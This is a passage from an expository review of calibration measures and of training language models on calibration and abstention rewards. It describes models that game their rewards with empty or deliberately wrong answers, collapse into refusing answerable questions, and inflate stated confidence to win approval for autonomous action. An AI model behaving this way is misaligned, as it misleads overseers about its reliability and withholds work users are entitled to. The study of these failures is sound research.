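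Chance therefore inflates the error, especially on small tests. An honest system that spreads its stated probabilities evenly over ten bins has an expected error of roughly 1/√*N* on *N* questions, which is 0.10 for 100 questions and 0.02 for 2,500. With a hundred bins, the expected error on 2,500 questions is about 0.06. Published errors are hard to compare if the tests differed in size or binning.

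*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the error can also jump when the reports barely change. If a system states 0.5 for a hundred claims and fifty are true, its error is 0. If it instead states a hundred slightly different numbers, all within 0.001 of 0.5, and each number is its own bin, its error is about 0.5. With wider bins, the error can still jump when reports cross the edge of a bin.

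### Stating the base rate

In the ten-question example, the system could state 0.614, its average chance of being right, for every answer. Over many such tests, 61.4% of its answers would be right, so it would be perfectly calibrated. But its expected Brier score would be 0.614 × 0.386, or 0.237, compared with 0.150 for honest reports.

A user who hears 0.614 for every answer can't tell which answers are more likely to be right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, an answer is worth using only when its probability is above 0.75. This user would therefore use none of the answers and score 0, while a user who hears the honest figures would use the first four and expect 2.56 points.

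On a single test, calibration error can be lower for the uninformative report than for the honest one. If each stated value has its own bin, the honest system's expected error on the ten questions is 0.299, compared with 0.097 for stating 0.614 throughout. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives a case where more data doesn't help. The true probabilities lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3, so honest reports almost never repeat. Each one is compared with a single outcome and differs from it by at least 1/3, while the error from stating 0.5 for everything shrinks towards 0 as the sample grows.

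Coarser bins make this example less extreme, but they don't remove the incentive. Hartline and colleagues prove that, under every calibration measure known before theirs, a system that replaces all its reports with their average never gets a worse score, whatever the outcomes, so it can do this without knowing its base rate. A doctor scored this way on forecasts of tumor risk would have a reason to report numbers that differ from their real estimates.

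### What the Brier score adds

In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. Group the answers by stated probability. Let *q* be the probability stated in a group, *f* the share of the group's answers that were right, and *f̄* the share right overall. Then

Brier score = average of (*q* − *f*)² − average of (*f* − *f̄*)² + *f̄*(1 − *f̄*),

where each group counts in proportion to its size. The first part is calibration, and lower is better. The second is resolution, which measures how far the groups differ from one another in how often they are right, and higher is better. The third is uncertainty, which depends only on the overall share right.

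The table applies the split to three ways of reporting on the ten questions, using long-run frequencies.

| Report | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The honest probabilities | 0 | 0.087 | 0.237 | 0.150 |
| 0.614 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| Certain that 1 to 7 are right and 8 to 10 wrong | 0.051 | 0.062 | 0.237 | 0.226 |

The falsely certain system has worse calibration than the one that states the base rate, but a better Brier score, because its reports separate answers that are usually right from answers that are usually wrong. A better Brier score can therefore come from better calibration, better resolution, or a gain in one that outweighs a loss in the other. Across different tests, it can also come from easier questions, which change the uncertainty term.

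Foster and Hart (2023) illustrate the difference with weather that alternates between rain and sun. One forecaster says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one. The other says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25 respectively. Hartline and colleagues consider a forecaster halfway between them, who says 75% before rain and 25% before sun. This forecaster has a better Brier score than the one who always says 50% (0.0625 compared with 0.25), but a worse calibration error (0.25 compared with 0).

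Bad calibration is also easier to repair than a lack of information. If it rains on 20% of the days when a forecaster says 30%, a listener can read "30%" as 20%. Relabeling a forecast that is always 50% can't make it distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Foster and Hart call this repair *calibeating* when it is done as the forecasts arrive. According to *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026), the aim is to use someone else's forecasts to produce new ones whose loss is as low as the original loss minus its calibration part. With the 75% and 25% forecasts, a listener who notices that rain always follows "75%" can soon say 100% instead, and bring the average loss close to 0.

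### Calibration without knowledge

Calibration theorists knew about the base-rate strategy. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid notes that a forecaster who always states the long-term frequency of rain is well calibrated by his definition, so calibration can't be sufficient for good forecasts.

Dawid's main theorem concerns forecasters whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who see each day's weather before forecasting the next. Such a forecaster assigns probability 1 to being well calibrated in the long run, yet real forecasters often turn out to be badly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster states a median for each day's temperature, and 80% of the temperatures turn out higher. By the forecaster's own probabilities, each day had an even chance of being above the median whatever had happened before, so the record must be a fluke. Dawid concludes that correcting such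 forecasts in light of the record is incoherent, even though it seems sensible.

The theorem also suggests a stricter test, because it covers any selection of days as long as the evaluator chooses each day using only information available beforehand. For example, the evaluator could look only at days that follow a rainy day. If rain tends to follow rain, the forecaster who always states the overall frequency will fail. But nobody can pass every such test on a finite record, because some selection of days will always contain mostly rain.

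A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing the long-term frequency. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who controls the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The actual frequency of rain is then 100% for forecasts below 50% and 0% for the rest, so the calibration error is at least 0.5. If the forecaster chooses each forecast partly at random, the opponent can know the probability of each forecast but not which one will be drawn. Foster and Vohra prove that the forecaster can then get the stated and actual frequencies as close as desired, whatever the weather.

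In *Calibrated Forecasts*, Hart (2022) writes up a short proof, which he first gave in 1995, that a forecaster can be calibrated against all weather by randomising. A forecaster who knew Nature's strategy for choosing the weather, including any randomness in it, could announce the true probability of rain each day and be calibrated apart from luck. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that, in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who could guarantee a result by knowing the opponent's strategy can also guarantee it without knowing, by randomising. Hart shows that *N*³ days are enough for an error of at most 1/*N*, so a thousand days are enough for an error of 0.1 and a million for 0.01.

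These forecasts may contain no information about tomorrow. The method needs feedback after every forecast, so a language model couldn't use it on an ordinary benchmark, which gives no feedback between questions. But a developer who knows a model's accuracy on similar questions can use the base-rate strategy.

### Measures that do not reward misreporting

Researchers have recently studied whether a calibration measure can avoid rewarding these strategies. A measure is *truthful* if a system that knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by reporting them. This is like propriety for a scoring rule, but applied to a whole set of reports. A useful measure also has to be *complete*, meaning that the error of a calibrated system approaches zero as the sample grows, and *sound*, meaning that the error of a miscalibrated one does not. The Brier score is truthful but not complete,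 because a forecaster who correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads loses 0.25 on every toss.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) found that none of the existing measures it examined had all three properties. In one example, the weather follows blocks of three days, in which the first day is equally likely to be wet or dry, the second is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster gives the chance of rain as 50%, 0% and 100%. By chance, slightly more or fewer than half of the "50%" days will usually be wet, so the forecaster's calibration error is small but above 0.

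A strategic forecaster also says 50% on the first day. If it rains, the forecaster says 50% again on the second day, which is sure to be dry. If it doesn't rain, the forecaster says 50% on the third day, which is sure to be wet. Each block then has one wet and one dry day at 50%, so the calibration error is exactly 0. The forecaster achieves this by pretending not to know the weather on one of the days, which doubles the average Brier score from 0.083 to 0.167.

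The problem extends beyond special patterns like this one. Smooth calibration error is a common alternative to ECE that avoids sudden jumps by treating nearby reports alike. Haghtalab and colleagues show that for any independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, some strategy achieves a much lower smooth calibration error than honest reporting. Their remedy is to calculate the error on a random selection of the days. A forecaster who doesn't know which past errors will count can't reliably cancel them. Honest reporting then has an expected error within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

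Hartline and colleagues achieve exact truthfulness when the outcomes are independent and the system makes all its forecasts before seeing any of them, as in most benchmarks. Their measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), works as follows:

1. Choose a cutoff between 0 and 1 at random, and put the reports below it in one bin and the rest in another.
2. In each bin, add up the differences between reports and outcomes, and square the total.
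3. Add the two squares and divide by *N*².
4. Average the result over all possible cutoffs.

Importantly, the formula does not divide by the number of reports in each bin. A common version of binned calibration error does: it squares the total difference between outcomes and reports in each bin, then divides by the number of reports there. For *n* honest forecasts of a fair coin, the expected square is *n*/4, so dividing by *n* leaves 1/4 whatever the size of the bin. Ten bins then add ten times as much expected error as one, and a system can improve its score by making its reports alike. Without the division, luck adds the same total error on average however the reports fall into bins, because the variances of independent outcomes add up, and misreporting can only increase the expected error.

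The table compares the expected results on the ten questions. For ECE, each stated value has its own bin.

| Report | ECE | ATB | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The honest probabilities | 0.299 | 0.015 | 0.150 |
| 0.614 for every answer | 0.097 | 0.015 | 0.237 |
| Certain that 1 to 7 are right and 8 to 10 wrong | 0.226 | 0.044 | 0.226 |

ECE ranks the honest report last, while ATB ranks it first, tied with the base rate. If an examiner drew ten questions at random from a large pool with the same mix of difficulty, the honest report would beat the base rate under ATB, at 0.015 against 0.024. Both figures shrink in proportion as the test gets longer, because both reports are calibrated and completeness requires their errors to vanish. A truthful calibration measure therefore removes the reward for hiding knowledge, but gives almost no reward for reporting it on a long test.

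Gokul and colleagues prove that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful when a forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. Their simplest example uses a measure that ignores the order of events. Suppose ten fair coin tosses are followed by ten events that are certain to happen. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten tosses come up tails. Honest forecasts of 50% for heads would then look badly calibrated. If the forecaster also says 50% for the ten certain events, half of the twenty forecasts come true and the record looks perfect.

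Such opportunities are rare, so the gain from exploiting them can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues build measures under which the possible gain from dishonesty shrinks almost exponentially as the sequence gets longer. They take an ordinary calibration error, subtract an allowance for bad luck, and add a small multiple of the Brier score.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions, reports both accuracy and a calibration error, which is based on each model's stated confidence in its answers. When Kalai and colleagues reviewed it in mid-2025, most models had calibration errors above 70%, and all had accuracy below 30%. A model that answered 10% of the questions correctly and always stated 85% confidence would have a calibration error of 75%.

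Neither the choice of bins nor the sample size can explain errors that large. With ordinary binning and 2,500 questions, chance accounts for only a few percentage points. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, whatever the bins. The choice of bins matters more for models that are overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, because those errors can cancel within a bin.

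A lower error on this exam would still be weak evidence that a model had become better at recognising its mistakes. A model that always gives 90% confidence has an error of 80 points if it answers 10% of the questions correctly and 30 points if it answers 60% correctly, but its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases. A model with 20% accuracy could also give 20% confidence on every question and have an expected error below one point.

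How the evaluator treats unanswered questions can also change the calibration error. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions with 90% confidence, gets 30 right, and declines the other 40. If the evaluator leaves out the declined questions, the calibration error is 40%. If the evaluator counts them as wrong answers with 0% confidence, they form a perfectly calibrated bin and the error falls to 24%. If the model attaches 90% confidence to its refusals and the evaluator counts them as wrong, the error is 60%.

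"Humanity's Last Exam" suggests that high calibration error may indicate hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that either can occur without the other. A model that always gives a false answer with 0% confidence hallucinates every time but has no calibration error, while calibration error is 100% for a model that never hallucinates but gives every right answer with 0% confidence.

### Calibration over texts

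Calibration can also describe the texts a language model produces, rather than the confidence it states. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, which gives it a probability for every possible text. The model is calibrated in this sense if the kinds of reply to which it assigns a high probability appear about as often in its output as in the training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that such a model must sometimes be wrong about facts missing from its training data. Its error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data.

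The theorem applies to a simplified world with the following assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, which chance picked from a finite list with equal odds, independently of all other answers. No pattern can help the model work it out.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- The training examples contain no errors. Some of them say "I don't know", which always counts as a valid reply.
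- The test questions come from the same distribution as the *N* training examples.

Let *s* be the number of questions that the training data answered exactly once, divided by *N*, and let *m* be the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. A reply is "favored" if the model gives it a probability above 1/*m*, and *δ* is the difference between the share of the model's own replies that are favored and the share of training replies that are. This is a weak standard, because a model that spreads its probability evenly over all possible replies favors none of them and so has a *δ* of 0, even though its probabilities don't distinguish correct replies from incorrect ones. Similarly, a forecaster who always states the base rate can be calibrated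 without distinguishing one case from another.

For birthdays, *m* is 364. If 20% of the training examples are one-off birthdays and *δ* is 0, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 18% with a hundred million examples, but only about 8% with one million and nothing with ten thousand. In Kalai and colleagues' proof, a calibrated model that memorises its examples has an error rate of about 20% at most when *N* is large, so the bound is nearly as high as possible in that case.

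The argument relies on Alan Turing's idea that the share of examples that appear only once is a good estimate of how often new questions will concern facts that never appeared. The model has no information about these facts, but a calibrated model gives definite answers to such questions about as often as the training text does. For instance, an obituary usually gives a date of birth, so a model that imitates obituaries will also give one. If it has never seen the person's birthday, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

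The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" about every fact it hasn't seen, but the phrase would then appear more often in its output than in the training text. In the birthday example, *δ* would rise to about 20%, and the theorem would no longer imply any errors. Pretraining discourages this because it minimises the logarithmic loss. If favored replies are too common or too rare, scaling all their probabilities up or down by the same factor lowers the loss. Later training can change this, and Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that avoids hallucination should end up poorly calibrated in this sense.

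Models also make errors that missing facts don't explain. They rarely get national capitals wrong, as one would expect from the theorem, because the training data mentions them repeatedly. But they have often invented books and articles, even though real publications usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles.

A model can still state its confidence accurately. If it guesses a stranger's birthday and states a 1-in-365 chance of being right, its stated confidence is well calibrated, though its answer is almost always wrong. If it claims 95% instead, its confidence is badly calibrated. A model that declines to guess and states accurate probabilities for its other answers avoids both wrong guesses and badly calibrated confidence, but its *δ* is larger. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the high calibration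 errors on Humanity's Last Exam, which are calculated from the confidence that models state.

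## Training language models on a proper score

A strictly proper score makes the honest probability the best one to report for a given answer. When a developer uses the score as a reward, however, the model also chooses the answer, and a strictly proper score does not guarantee that a good answer earns a higher reward. Training on the score can therefore change the answers as well as the stated probabilities.

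### Perfect scores for wrong answers

A system graded on the Brier score alone can get a perfect score by giving absurd answers and stating a probability of 0 that they are right. An honest report loses *p*(1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the probability that the answer is right, and this loss is largest at *p* = 0.5.

Training changes a model in small steps, so it also matters how a slightly better or worse answer changes the score. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that under the Brier score alone, a calibrated model gains from a slightly better answer only if *p* is above 0.5. Below 0.5, it gains by making the answer slightly worse and lowering its stated confidence to match. Training on this score therefore pushes the model toward worse answers on hard questions, such as questions 8 to 10.

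In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model that answered 63.0% of their test questions correctly and trained it further on the Brier score alone. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell to 0%, while its Brier score and calibration error were both a perfect 0. In another run, they applied the training only to the part of the reply that assessed and stated the confidence. This removed the incentive for bad answers, and accuracy was 62.0%.

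### Adding a reward for being right

The main proposal in the same paper is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is the combination described earlier, 1 point for a correct answer minus the Brier score, or *y* − (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *y* the outcome. Its expected value is

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

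Stating the true confidence removes the last term and leaves *p*², which rises with *p*. The model therefore scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence in that answer. A deliberately wrong answer stated with a confidence of 0 earns 0.

Che and colleagues found a weakness in this reward. If a model gives only wrong answers with a confidence of 0, a right answer with the same confidence would earn 1 point minus a penalty of 1. The model therefore gains nothing by improving its answers alone, and it would lose points by raising its confidence alone. It could get stuck there, because it would have to change both together. If a correct answer earns more than 1 point before the penalty, better answers increase the reward even at zero confidence. Che and colleagues use 2 points in their experiments.

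### Why the logarithmic score is riskier

Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score seems harmless, since both are strictly proper. The expected reward for an honest report is then

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.2, this is 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model scores higher on average by giving one instead of its best answer. The same is true whenever its best answer has a probability below about 0.65 of being correct. The table gives the expected totals for the ten questions.

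| Strategy | Minus Brier | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness minus logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest on all ten | −1.50 | 4.64 | 1.58 |
| Honest on 1 to 5, deliberately wrong on 6 to 10 | −0.52 | 3.82 | 2.65 |
| Deliberately wrong on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for a reward that combines correctness with a proper score. For any stated probability *q*, the points for a correct answer must be at least the loss if the answer is right minus the loss if it is wrong. For the Brier score, this difference is 1 − 2*q*, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − *q*)/*q*), which grows without limit as *q* approaches 0, so no fixed number of points is enough. If a developer limited stated probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, about 4.6 points would be enough.

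The paper tested this with a guessing game with five options. The model saw up to five random draws, predicted the next one and stated its confidence. The instructions also allowed an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. When the reward was correctness minus the Brier score, the trained model was right 34.4% of the time. When the reward used the logarithmic score instead, the model gave the invalid answer almost every time and was never right.

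The game was designed to produce this failure, with few chances above 0.65 and instructions that mentioned the option of answering wrongly on purpose. On ordinary questions, a model trained on the logarithmic version showed no sign of doing this and was still 59.5% accurate, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. A reward can therefore have a bad optimum that training doesn't reach, though developers can't count on training to miss it.

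### What RLCR achieved

For the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning and answer, discussed what might be wrong and stated how confident it was.

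The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. In the third row, a second model of the same size estimates the probability that each answer is right.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness alone, with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
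| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR removed most of the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. On mathematics problems, it reached 72.7% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.10, while training on correctness alone reached 72.9% with an error of 0.26. The second model did equally well on these problems, but it has to run alongside the first.

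A system can get a low calibration error by stating the same confidence every time, so the Brier score is a useful check. A system with 62.1% accuracy that always stated 62.1% would have a Brier score of 0.235. The RLCR model scored 0.21, which is slightly better. It gave the right answer higher confidence than the wrong one in about 69% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The model trained on correctness alone got exactly 50%, so its stated confidence contained no information about which answers were right.

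The reward accounted for most of the improvement. When the model trained only on correctness was asked to discuss its doubts before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was just 0.09 even without that discussion. The gains varied more across other models. RLCR reduced the error from 0.38 to 0.09 on OLMo 2, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 on Qwen3-8B.

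One version of the model learned from 500 sample discussions of doubt written by a stronger model before RLCR training on mathematics. On other subjects, it often found the right answer in its reasoning and then gave an unrelated number, which looked like deliberate error. Its accuracy on those subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for the version trained with RLCR alone. Adding an instruction not to put arbitrary numbers in the answer raised its accuracy to 49.8%, so the errors probably came from a habit learned in the mathematics training rather than a strategy for earning the calibration reward.

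### Stating a threshold during training

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the same reward by a different route in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They are a different group from the Wu and colleagues behind the Behavioral Alignment Score. They first tried training a model to follow stated thresholds. For each question, they drew a threshold *t* at random between 0 and 1, told the model what it was, and deducted *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The model's refusals hardly changed with *t*, and it refused too often even when *t* was 0. Moon trained a model on worked examples instead, and also failed to get consistent behaviour at new thresholds.

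The size of the penalties may explain the excessive refusals. The penalty for an error is 1 point at *t* = 0.5 but 99 points at *t* = 0.99, and its average over all thresholds is infinite. A model that hasn't yet learned to use *t* therefore does best by refusing any question it might get wrong.

The team then had the model always answer and state a confidence, and used a program to apply the threshold. Averaging a rescaled version of the reward over all thresholds gives *y* − (*q* − *y*)², which is the RLCR reward, by the argument used earlier for the Brier score. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The table compares the trained model with the same model trained on correctness alone, with both tested on competition problems.

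| Test | Correctness alone: accuracy | Calibration error | Averaged reward: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.5% | 0.223 | 75.5% | 0.032 |
| AIME 2025 | 60.8% | 0.301 | 62.1% | 0.077 |
| BeyondAIME | 36.1% | 0.560 | 39.5% | 0.177 |

GPT-5 solved 68.0% of the BeyondAIME problems, far more than the small model, but its stated confidence was less informative. Its Brier score was 0.208, barely better than the 0.218 it would have got by always stating 68%. The small model scored 0.161, compared with 0.239 for always stating its own accuracy. The comparison favours the small model because it had trained on similar problems, while GPT-5 only followed a prompt.

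The SimpleQA results only partly support Wu and colleagues' claim that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects independently of knowledge. After the mathematics training, the model's calibration error on SimpleQA fell from 0.821 to 0.459, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. It also became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right one received higher confidence 70% of the time, up from 56%. But the model was still far too confident. It answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, and stating 5.8% confidence every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.055, much better than the model's 0.341.

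### Rewarding abstention directly

A developer who knows how harmful errors will be could train a model using only the penalty that matches that harm. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) call this reinforced hesitation in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They based the reward on the penalty rule described earlier and trained a separate model for each value of *L*.

One set of models was trained on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. With the penalty *L* set to 0, the model answered everything and got about 15% wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the models declined 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model declined everything.

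A 4-billion-parameter model showed a milder version of the same trade-off on difficult mathematics problems. The table gives the published rates for three of the models and the scores that follow from those rates under different penalties. The share right for *L* = 10 is calculated from the other rates.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score if errors are free | Score with *L* = 1 | Score with *L* = 10 |
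|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 63 | 60 | 35 |

Among these three, each model did best under the penalty it trained on. Across all five models and penalties, this was true in three cases, and models trained on neighbouring penalties were close in the other two. A single model trained on all the penalties, with the current one stated in the prompt, became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose and did not match the separate models.

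Mohamadi and colleagues also compared their models with one trained in the style of RLCR, which answered only when its stated confidence passed a threshold. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the specialised models scored higher under every penalty above 0, especially when the penalty was large. This may be because the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so it gives little reward for distinguishing 90% confidence from 97%, which is the distinction that matters when *L* is 10 or more.

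A system can also use abstentions to decide which questions to pass to another model. In the logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues asked the most cautious working model first and, when it declined to answer, passed the question to a bolder one. This gave 88.1% accuracy with an average of 2.2 attempts per puzzle.

### When a model stops answering

Che and colleagues argue that training with an error penalty can lead a model to abstain even on questions it can answer reliably. The model that declined every puzzle under *L* = 20 may be an example of this.

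The reward changes a model's tendency to answer in proportion to *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the probability that it answers, because a model that almost never answers gets almost no training signal that answering would increase its reward. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which should pull the model back, but Che and colleagues show that this pull contains the same factor. The factor is 0.25 at *s* = 0.5 and about 0.001 at *s* = 0.001, so both the reward's effect and the penalty's pull become about 250 times weaker. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards 0 as the model stops losing points, so the training curve appears to show progress.

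In their analysis, the collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average. This is true of the ten questions with *L* = 3, even though four answers are worth giving.
- The model's decisions on different questions share some of the same internal settings, so that learning to decline hard questions also makes it decline easy ones.
- Abstaining is one of the actions the model chooses between during training.

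To test the theory, researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions, limiting the first word of each reply to a choice between answering and refusing. On 500 separate questions of a kind the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000, which shows that training on hard questions had made the model refuse easy ones.

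A larger model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps, answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered on most of the questions. That was a single run, and both models come from the same family. Che and colleagues also built the mix of questions so that answering all of them would lose points.

The results on logic puzzles roughly fit this account. The model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained without a penalty would score about 0.04 per puzzle with *L* = 5 but −0.76 with *L* = 10. The model trained with *L* = 10 nearly collapsed, declining 97% of easy puzzles around step 80, but it recovered and declined only 10% by step 300.

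A common training method can also change the penalty without the developer noticing. It samples several replies to a question, subtracts their average reward from each, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose one of eight replies is a wrong answer and the other seven are abstentions. The wrong answer gets a value of −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty was 1 point or 100. The model then learns as if *L* were 1, with a threshold of 0.5. If the intended penalty was 4.5, the model will learn to give answers that are 50–82% likely to be right, which lose points on average under that penalty.

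Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question in training, rewarding it for correctness and for accurate confidence, and applying a threshold only when the model is in use. When they did this with the smaller model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69% and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. If both figures refer to the same questions, always stating 69% confidence would have scored about 0.21, so the better Brier score may come mostly from better answers. They read the confidence from the model's internal state with a simple linear formula, so the result doesn't show that a model could learn to state it in words.

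### Training a separate judge

The developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate system to decide which answers to release. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares this approach with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. At a threshold *t*, a right answer earned 1 − *t* points, a wrong one lost *t* and an abstention earned 0. The reinforcement learning runs used 504 trivia questions and thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. Four versions of the training differed in the number of replies compared at once, whether each question appeared with one threshold or all three, and whether the reward used the stated threshold or a fixed 0.75.

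The alternatives started from the original model's answers. A filter converted the model's confidence in each answer to a probability, using 500 questions with known answers. Like Moon's external program, it released an answer only if this probability exceeded *t*. A learned selector worked the same way after extra training on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. The table gives average results for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in training.

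| Method | TriviaQA: score | Answered | Wrong when answered | NQ-Open: score | Answered | Wrong when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Filter | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |

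On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. It scored 0.018 points higher, with a 99% interval of 0.010 to 0.026. A person reviewed 150 replies, and correcting the exact-match grader's mistakes among them hardly changed this result. On NQ-Open, which neither the selector nor its probability conversion had used, every method scored below 0, the score for not answering.

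The differences between the reinforcement learning versions were inconclusive. Making the reward follow the threshold raised the score by 0.036 on average, but the 99% interval ran from −0.022 to 0.084. It also didn't make the model more responsive to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the share of answered questions by 2.0 percentage points with this reward and by 2.2 points with a fixed penalty.

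According to the paper, one obstacle is that raising the threshold has no effect on training when every sampled reply to a question is an answer. The higher threshold lowers all the rewards equally, and the training method cancels that change when it subtracts the average reward. A model that always answers therefore learns nothing about the penalty for errors. A similar problem keeps a model that always abstains from learning the benefit of answering.

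These results favour the selector for a developer with a small budget, but they do not show that longer reinforcement learning would fail. The three selector runs took 1.9 hours and the twelve reinforcement learning runs took 23.7 hours, although the selector used more questions. The selector's training minimised the logarithmic loss, which was safe here because the selector had no control over the answers and so could not learn to make them wrong.

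### Rewards for sounding sure

The correctness term in RLCR doesn't distort the stated confidence, because it depends only on the answer. A reward that depends on the confidence itself does. Suppose a system loses its Brier score but also earns *b* times its stated probability *q*, perhaps because human raters prefer confident replies. Apart from a constant, its expected reward is

*bq* − (*q* − *p*)²,

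which is highest at *q* = *p* + *b*/2, or at 1 if that sum is larger. With *b* = 0.2, a system that believes 0.6 should state 0.7.

If everyone knows *b*, this exaggeration does limited harm, since a listener can subtract 0.1 from any figure below 1. A bonus for approval at a fixed threshold does more harm. Suppose a coding assistant states its confidence in each proposed change, a person approves changes at 0.90 or above, and the assistant earns an extra 0.05 points for each approval. Raising a report from *p* to 0.90 loses (0.90 − *p*)² points on average, which is less than the bonus whenever *p* is above about 0.68. If the ten questions were proposed changes, the assistant would state 0.90 for numbers 3, 4 and 5, whose real probabilities are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. The person could not use the reports to tell these three changes apart.

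Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse this situation for systems that need approval to act. They consider three goals: choosing the most useful action (helpfulness), stating its true probability of success (calibration), and acting without asking permission (autonomy). They prove that if the approval threshold is fixed and some of the most useful actions fall below it, a system can fully achieve any two of these goals but not all three. It can be honest and accept refusals, exaggerate and go ahead, or choose safer, less useful actions that it can honestly call likely to succeed.

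The proof concerns the payoffs in a mathematical model. Much of it rests on an older result, which the paper acknowledges. A strictly proper score stops being strictly proper when the system also receives a reward that depends on its report. The paper adds the choice of action, the size of the exaggeration, and a proof that, under certain conditions, a sharp threshold is the approver's best rule even though it creates an incentive to evade it. Another theorem shows that, for one family of randomised policies, gradient-based training moves away from calibrated reports whenever there is any reward for autonomy.

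None of this proves that a particular language model will exaggerate. The theoretical model assumes a single decision with fixed rewards, and the impossibility applies only to achieving all three goals perfectly. If approvals are rewarded much less than calibration, the exaggeration is small but hard to detect. The number of observations needed to detect it grows at least with the inverse square of its size, so a gap of 0.01 takes about a hundred times as many as a gap of 0.1.

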